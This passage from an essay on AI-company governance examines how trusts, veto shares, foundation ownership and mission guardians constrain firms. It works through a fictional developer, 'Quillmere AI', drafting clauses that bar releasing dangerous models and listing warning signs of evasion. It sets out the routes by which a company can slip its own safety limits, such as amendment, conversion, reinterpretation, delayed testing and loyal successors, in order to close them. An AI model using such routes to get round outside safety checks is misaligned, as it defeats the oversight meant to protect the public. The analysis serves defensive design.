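Only the trustees could have ended the trust's control, and they nearly did by selling the company. An outside official blocked the sale, partly because voters cared about jobs. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking it cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which about $850 million belonged to the trust. So the design protected the town's interest in the company, possibly at the expense of the schoolchildren the trust was for. A drafter who gives an outside official a veto should write down what the official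 should protect.

### Purpose trusts and veto shares

In 2022, Yvon Chouinard's family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company he founded, then worth about $3 billion. A nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective received the nonvoting shares, 98% of the total, and uses the dividends to fight climate change and protect land. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received the other 2%, which carry all the votes. It chooses the directors and must approve changes to the charter.

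A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named people, so it can last for a very long time. But it may have no beneficiary who can sue a trustee for neglecting the aim, and the trust's documents must therefore give someone else that right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a kind of purpose trust.

Patagonia's arrangement has faced little pressure. The company has no outside investors demanding a return, and the family and its advisers, who designed the trust, still guide it. They could probably weaken it if they all wanted to, but they chose it only recently. It will be tested more seriously when people who never knew Chouinard run the trust during a bad year.

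A veto share is simpler. An outside body holds one share whose only power is to block changes to certain clauses. Some small European firms, including the search engine Ecosia, have given such a share to the Purpose Foundation, which exists to stop owners from selling companies that have promised to stay independent.

The news agency Reuters is the best test of this design. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a single "founders share" to protect its independence and freedom from bias. A separate company with its own trustees holds the share, which can outvote all the others on changes to the protected rules. Those rules barred any investor from owning 15% or more of Reuters.

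In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters, which would give the Thomson family about 53% of the combined business. The trustees could have refused, but they let the family exceed the ownership cap after it promised to support Reuters' principles. The founders share continued in the merged company. The trustees probably had good reasons, since Reuters was the smaller company in a difficult market and the family had a reputation for leaving editors alone. But they waived the cap as soon as somebody made a serious offer. A veto holder can always consent, so a drafter should decide which clauses the holder may waive and whether anyone else must agree.

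### How foundation-owned firms perform

Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own businesses, so researchers can compare them with other owners. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a Danish estimate that about 60% of such companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Studies have mostly found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as similar firms.

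These results are evidence against the common fear that a company without profit-seeking owners in control will decay. They don't show that foundation ownership makes a company last, because founders usually give a business to a foundation after it has already succeeded for decades.

Ignoring firms' ages could make foundations look much more effective than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 new firms, 20 are left after 20 years, 12 after 40 and 10 after 60. Only 12% of new firms survive 40 years, but half of the 20-year-old firms survive another 40. If founders gave only 20-year-old firms to foundations, and foundations had no effect on survival, a comparison that ignored age would still show 50% of foundation-owned firms surviving 40 years, against 12% of new firms.

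Good studies reduce this problem by comparing firms of similar age, size and industry, but they can't account for differences that nobody records, such as whether a founder cared more about the company's future than about money. Tax rules also encourage some owners to choose foundations. Survival is the wrong measure for an AI developer in any case, because a company can thrive for a century after dropping the commitment its guardian was supposed to protect.

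### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who go too far

Most of this evidence concerns guardians who might do too little, but two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter, warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* about guardians who do too much. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. By their account, Ben & Jerry's was the only company to use such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

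When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The two companies kept their disagreements mostly private for about twenty years. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories, which meant not renewing its Israeli partner's licence. More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel. Several of those states sold Unilever shares, including $111 million held by a New York pension fund, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*.

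In 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business there. Sales in the territories continued, and the board lost any say over them. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt the investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their point that several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI afterwards, which weakened the mission the directors had tried to protect.

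The warning is worth taking seriously because a guardian who uses a drastic power without preparing for the response can leave the mission worse off. The quarrel also continued after the boycott, when Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its activism (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Altiorem's summary puts Unilever's loss at almost $10 billion in a very short time. But Unilever also warned investors that week that rising costs would squeeze its profits, so it's hard to know how much of the loss the boycott caused. Two failures among three companies are also too few to establish a general rule.

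The best reply is that guardians can't protect anything without power. Ben & Jerry's board failed in the end because Unilever could transfer the business to someone else, and a judge refused the board's request to stop the transfer. A clause that bound successors, or required the board's consent to such a transfer, might have produced a different result. On this reading, the board had enough power to challenge Unilever but not enough to win, much like OpenAI's directors in 2023.

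Fried and Reiter prefer a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of investors end the arrangement. In May 2026, before Anthropic changed its override rules for the listing, they praised the company for having one. They accept that a kill switch also makes guardians less effective. That may still be a good tradeoff for an ice cream company, where investors bear most of the cost of a guardian's mistake, but it is a worse one for an AI developer. If a guardian wrongly stops a model, investors lose money, but if investors wrongly remove the guardian, the harm could fall on people who own no shares. Investors also gain from the risk that the guardian is there to limit.

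A better protection against overreach is to give the guardian strong powers over a short list of decisions. Ben & Jerry's board had a mission that covered almost any political question. A guardian that can stop a dangerous release but has no say over the company's foreign policy or advertising has fewer chances to start an unnecessary fight. The guardian should also have to publish its reasons within a few days, and an outside body should be able to remove a member for misconduct.

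### Matching the design to the route

The table lists what each design can do on its own. The last column is inference, because AI developers have tested few of these designs. None of them reliably stops a company from postponing its own tests, so a constraint also needs fixed dates.

| Design | Route it mainly blocks | Route it leaves open | Nearest form for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding the incumbent | Amendment | Reinterpretation, including a new text that overrides the exclusion | Looser safety rules that cover only models whose training starts after the proposal |
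| Higher threshold for key clauses | Amendment | Reinterpretation; fresh start | A separate vote for the guardian on a list of named clauses |
| Two votes with an election between them | Hurried amendment | Amendment by a group that controls both votes | Two board votes a year apart, with the guardian electing directors in between |
| Ban on consecutive terms | None completely, but it weakens the motive to evade | Loyal successor | A pause of fixed length that also covers internal use |
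| American two-term limit | Amendment | Reinterpretation; loyal successor | A permanent ban that names the forbidden result |
| Foundation with most of the votes | Fresh start through a takeover | Loyal successor; a sale that the foundation itself wants | OpenAI's Foundation, if most of its directors sat on no other OpenAI board |
| Official power to block a sale, as at Hershey | Fresh start through a sale | Amendment of internal policies | An attorney general's consent to any change of control |
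| Purpose trust | Fresh start through a sale by heirs or investors | Loyal successor | Anthropic's trust, with an outside body that can sue the trustees |
| Veto share | Amendment; fresh start | Loyal successor, if the company influences who holds the share | One share, held by an independent body, that can block changes to the safety clauses |

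## Draft a constraint and test it: a worked example

Quillmere AI and all its numbers are fictional. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation founded in 2024, with 100 million shares that carry one vote each. Its two founders own 34%, venture funds 30%, a cloud-computing company 22% and the staff 14%. A five-member trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, including the chief executive, who is one of the founders. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting the chief executive.

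Quillmere's draft safety policy reads: "We will not deploy a model above threshold X without adequate safeguards. The board may amend this policy."

### Five ways to defeat the first draft

Suppose a profitable model is ready, it is above the threshold, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway.

| Route | The move | Votes needed | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The board deletes the first sentence a week before the launch | Four of seven directors, or three at a thin meeting | A new version of the policy, if Quillmere publishes it |
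| Fresh start | Quillmere licenses the model to a new subsidiary that never adopted the policy | None | An unfamiliar company name in the terms of service |
| Reinterpretation | Managers decide that the existing filters are "adequate" | None | A release with no account of how anyone judged the safeguards |
| Loyal successor | The trustees replace one independent director with a friend of the chief executive, who then votes for the release | Three of five trustees, then four of seven directors | A new director with old business ties to the founders |
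| Delay | Quillmere calls the release a "preview" and puts off the threshold test | None | A widely used model with no test results |

Three of the five moves need no vote, so the trust's majority on the board helps against them only if its directors find out in time.

Even the amendment takes fewer votes than it seems to. Under Delaware's default rules, a board can meet with a majority of its directors and decide by a majority of those present. If two of the trust's four directors miss the meeting, the other three can delete the rule by a vote of three to two.

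### A two-thirds vote that half the shares can avoid

Quillmere's lawyers might respond by copying the rule into the charter and requiring two-thirds of the shareholders' votes to change it. The founders and the venture funds have 64% between them, so they would fall just short. They also couldn't lower the threshold first, because under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, repealing a two-thirds requirement takes the same two-thirds vote.

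The count should go by who votes the shares, which may not be who owns them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. If Quillmere's staff gave 3% of the company to a charity whose shares the chief executive votes, his side would have 67% of the votes and could amend the charter.

The founders and funds can also escape the rule with 64% of the votes by converting Quillmere into a Nevada corporation with a new charter that lacks it. The board has to propose the conversion, which then needs only a simple majority of the votes.

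The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed this kind of move in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024). The Trade Desk's charter required two-thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles. Its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation whose charter would be inconsistent with some of them. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so he was almost certain to win a simple majority. A shareholder sued, arguing that the conversion needed two-thirds because it would repeal the protected articles.

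The court disagreed. In Delaware, an action valid under one section of the corporation law stays valid even if another section would have forbidden the same result. The two-thirds rule covered amendments, and a conversion falls under a different section. The clause applied despite "any provision of law that might otherwise permit a lesser vote", but that wording did not change the outcome.

The opinion also reviews a 1992 case about a charter that restricted changes made "by amendment ... or otherwise". The court held that "or otherwise" was too vague to cover a merger, so a drafter has to name each kind of transaction. For companies incorporated before August 2022, Delaware automatically extends any restriction on mergers to conversions. Quillmere was incorporated later, so its charter has to name conversions explicitly.

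### Redrafting one clause at a time

The redraft starts with the trigger.

> Quillmere may not release a model, or use it in its own work, if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on the Schedule A tests is 50% or more. The ban ends when the model's safeguards block at least 99% of the assessor's attacks.

Using the upper end of the interval gives Quillmere a reason to test thoroughly. If a model completes 42 of 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 32% to 52%, so the ban applies. If it completes 168 of 400 tasks, its score is still 42%, but the interval narrows to 37%–47%, so Quillmere may release it.

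A constraint's verb matters as much as its number. In the trust deed of the Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, the trust's funders "hereby commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual posts. The words "intend to" weaken the promise, because a company that changed its mind could argue that it had honestly intended to comply when it signed. "May not" leaves less room for that argument.

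Somebody outside Quillmere then has to run the tests.

> An outside assessor tests each model within 30 days of the end of its training, and every model in use on 1 March and 1 September. A model without a current result counts as above the threshold.

This clause largely addresses evasion by delay, because a late test now blocks the release. If the assessor causes the delay, a replacement that an outside body has named in advance should take over.

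Two further rules, a waiting period and an exclusion for existing models, reduce the value of an amendment.

> A change that loosens this policy takes effect 180 days after Quillmere publishes the change. It never applies to a model whose training began before the publication date, or to a model built from such a model.

Without the last seven words, Quillmere could train an old model for another day and call it new. But developers often build new models from old ones, so those words may cover too much and keep a sensible change from ever taking effect. A drafter could let the exclusion lapse after two years, when the model that prompted the change would probably be out of date.

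The board could still delete the waiting period itself, so the clauses belong in the charter, with one that protects them all.

> Nobody may remove or weaken these clauses, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise, without the consent of four of the five trustees. Any subsidiary, successor or licensee must accept them in writing before it receives a model.

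Quillmere should also put the same terms in a contract with the trust. As the Delaware Court of Chancery noted, a conversion ends the old charter but leaves the company's existing obligations in place. If a court found a gap in the charter clause, the trust could still rely on the contract.

The trustees now have a veto, so it matters more who appoints them.

> The national science academy appoints the trustees and the assessor. It may not accept money from Quillmere, its investors or its staff. Each trustee serves a single six-year term and may not work for Quillmere for three years afterwards.

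Quillmere would still pay the assessor, but it would put five years' fees into an account it can't draw on. Otherwise it could punish the assessor for an unwelcome result by paying late.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. A company couldn't amend a statute, which is an advantage over any charter. But if the company's own directors picked the committee, they could still evade the constraint by appointing loyalists, much as a president can evade a term limit by installing a loyal successor.

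The remaining clause gives somebody the right to go to court.

> The trust may sue to enforce these clauses, and the academy may do so if the trust has not acted within 30 days. Either may ask a court to stop a release. Quillmere pays their reasonable costs.

The trust's right to sue should be written explicitly into the terms of its share as well as the contract. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware courts held that shareholders' general ability to sue a company's officers was not a special right of any class of stock, so a class had no separate vote when the company restricted that ability. If Quillmere's trust relied on shareholders' general rights, it might lose them in a vote it couldn't block.

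Someone also needs the power to sue the trustees if they neglect their duties. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Because the trust is supposed to restrain them, they might well sue a trustee for being too strict but have little reason to sue one for being too lenient. Quillmere's trust agreement should give the academy the right to sue too.

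### Why one open route spoils the rest

Suppose each of the five routes has a 10% chance of success over a decade, and the routes are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Closing one route completely would lower this only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Halving the chance of all five would lower it to about 23%, so under these assumptions, strengthening every clause a little is better than perfecting one.

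But the routes are unlikely to be independent. A chief executive who controls the board can probably amend the policy, reinterpret it and convert the company. The total risk would be 10% if the routes all succeeded in exactly the same circumstances, and 50% if no two of them ever succeeded together.

More seriously, the person trying to evade the limit can choose which route to try. Suppose the chances of success are 50% for reinterpretation, 40% for delay, 20% for a loyal successor, and 10% each for amendment and a fresh start. The table compares a company that gets one attempt, and picks the easiest route, with one that can try all five in turn. The figures for repeated attempts assume that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success.

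| Improvement | One attempt | All routes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 81% |
| Close amendment completely | 50% | 78% |
| Cut reinterpretation to 10% | 40% | 65% |
| Cut reinterpretation and delay to 10% each | 20% | 48% |

Closing the amendment route achieves almost nothing here, though drafters tend to think of it first. They should work on the weakest route until another becomes weaker. Repeated attempts are realistic, since Evo Morales went to the judges after losing a referendum and Pierre Nkurunziza did so after his amendment failed by one vote.

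The redraft changes what each route requires.

| Route | First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Three directors at a thin meeting | The board, a majority of shares and four trustees, followed by a 180-day wait that doesn't help existing models |
| Fresh start | No vote | The consent of four trustees |
| Reinterpretation | No vote | A false or mistaken result from the assessor |
| Loyal successor | Three trustees and a board majority | Four compliant trustees, whom the company didn't appoint and can't reappoint |
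| Delay | No vote | No benefit, because an untested model counts as above the threshold |

The assessor is now probably the weakest point, since one friendly or careless firm could clear a dangerous model without anybody casting a vote. The academy could send a quarter of the models, chosen at random, to a second assessor. An assessor who skewed every result would then have about a 32% chance of assessing four models without a second check. That is still too high, so the academy might also double-check every model that scores close to the threshold.

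### What each clause costs

Suppose a new Quillmere model brings in $5 million a day. A 30-day wait then costs up to $150 million in lost or postponed revenue, and a 180-day wait up to $900 million.

| Clause | Speed | Capital | Mistake it could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Extra days of testing | Little | A test that no longer measures the danger |
| Outside assessor | Up to 30 days for each model | Fees, and investors' fear of leaks | An incompetent assessor |
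| 180-day wait | None if the rule is sound | Up to $900 million if it blocks a safe model | A known error that lasts six months |
| No benefit for existing models | None for models started later | A finished model might never earn anything | A bad rule that outlives its repeal |
| Survival on merger | Longer negotiations | A lower price, or no buyer | Quillmere can't join a safer company that works differently |
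| Outside appointments | Empty seats while the academy decides | A discount on shares that don't control the board | Trustees who understand too little about AI |
| Right to sue | Weeks of delay if a court halts a launch | Legal fees for both sides | A court order based on a mistaken claim |

A company with patient investors can manage these costs, but they rise sharply for one that has borrowed heavily or promised its suppliers large payments. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. A company has to pay bills like these whether or not it can release a model.

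Financing terms can make a pause even more expensive. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A long pause might lower revenue and put some of that money at risk, although there is no evidence that Google has used the terms to influence a safety decision. Quillmere could add a clause that bars it from signing any financing agreement that penalises it for following its own safety policy. Some lenders would refuse or charge more, but it is better for Quillmere to find that out before a dispute.

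The cost of the merger clause is the hardest of the seven to estimate. If Quillmere ran short of money, its shareholders might lose their whole investment because the trustees had rejected the only buyer. A drafter could limit the veto to buyers who refuse to accept the clauses, which would protect the constraint without letting trustees choose the company's owner.

### Correcting a mistake without the company's control

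Quillmere's founders hold slightly more than a third of the votes, so they could block any correction that needed two-thirds, including one that made the rule stricter. The redraft avoids this by keeping the principles in the charter and putting the technical details in schedules, which can change without a shareholder vote.

> If the assessor finds in writing that a test or safeguard in the schedules is mistaken, four of the five trustees may replace it immediately. Quillmere may ask for a finding but not make one. A looser replacement lapses after 90 days unless the academy confirms it.

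If the assessor and trustees took 30 days to fix a faulty test that was blocking a safe model, the mistake would cost Quillmere about $150 million instead of $900 million. A stricter test would also take effect immediately, which matters if the old one has missed something dangerous.

This is the only change that can benefit a waiting model, so a company looking for a way out will try it. Quillmere's managers would have to persuade an assessor and four trustees whom they did not choose and cannot dismiss. They could still flood the assessor with requests, but a limit of two a year for each test would prevent that. The trustees should publish every correction with their reasons, so that outsiders can apply the four questions about fair revisions.

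The academy could also make mistakes or come under political pressure. The charter should name a second body that takes over if the academy dissolves, refuses the job or accepts money from Quillmere. But the drafter can't keep adding supervisors forever and eventually has to trust somebody, who should be a party that gains nothing from the release.

### An audit list

The list below gives warning signs in roughly the order they appear. The order is a judgement based on the presidential and company cases, and nobody has measured it. Early signs often look harmless. Nayib Bukele's allies replaced El Salvador's judges months before the new judges let him run again, and Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise to pause more than a year before it dropped the promise.

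An auditor should read past the summary of any document. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust that "generally has the authority" to choose a majority of the board. Someone who skipped over "generally" would miss that one of those seats needs extra approval. Definitions can also be in a separate document. Before the listing, loops found that Anthropic's public charter took its definition of "Founders" from an unpublished voting agreement.

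"Yes" in the last column means an outsider can normally check the item from public documents. Those documents have the least information about tests and about what the guardians are told, the two areas where a company can evade a limit without a vote.

| Order | Warning sign | Where to look | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule depends on an undefined word such as "adequate", or promises only an intention | Safety policy | Yes |
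| 2 | A key definition or override is in a private agreement | Charter, trust agreement, voting agreement | Partly: anyone can order a Delaware charter, but trust agreements are usually private |
| 3 | A lender or supplier can penalise the company for a pause | Financing contracts | Partly: listed companies file the most important ones |
| 4 | A guardian's seat stays empty, or a guardian takes a job at the company | Announcements, stock-market filings | Yes |
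| 5 | The guardians have no technical staff, or learn of serious incidents late | Interviews, internal incident reports | No |
| 6 | The company starts to call the rule ambiguous, impractical or out of date | Risk reports, blog posts, interviews with executives | Yes |
| 7 | A test is late, or its method changes as scores approach the threshold | Test records | Partly: the company may publish results but not the dates or rejected methods |
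| 8 | Exceptions or transitional clauses appear shortly before a release | Marked-up versions of the policy | Yes, if the company keeps old versions online |
| 9 | Redactions grow, or reports get later and vaguer | Successive public reports | Yes |
| 10 | The company creates a new subsidiary or share class, or proposes a merger or conversion | State registers, notices to shareholders | Partly: a private company can do much of this quietly |
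| 11 | A guardian or senior safety researcher resigns without a clear reason | Filings, press reports | Partly: the departure is usually public but the reason may not be |
| 12 | The company removes the limit, or crosses it and nothing happens | Safety policy, release announcements | Yes |
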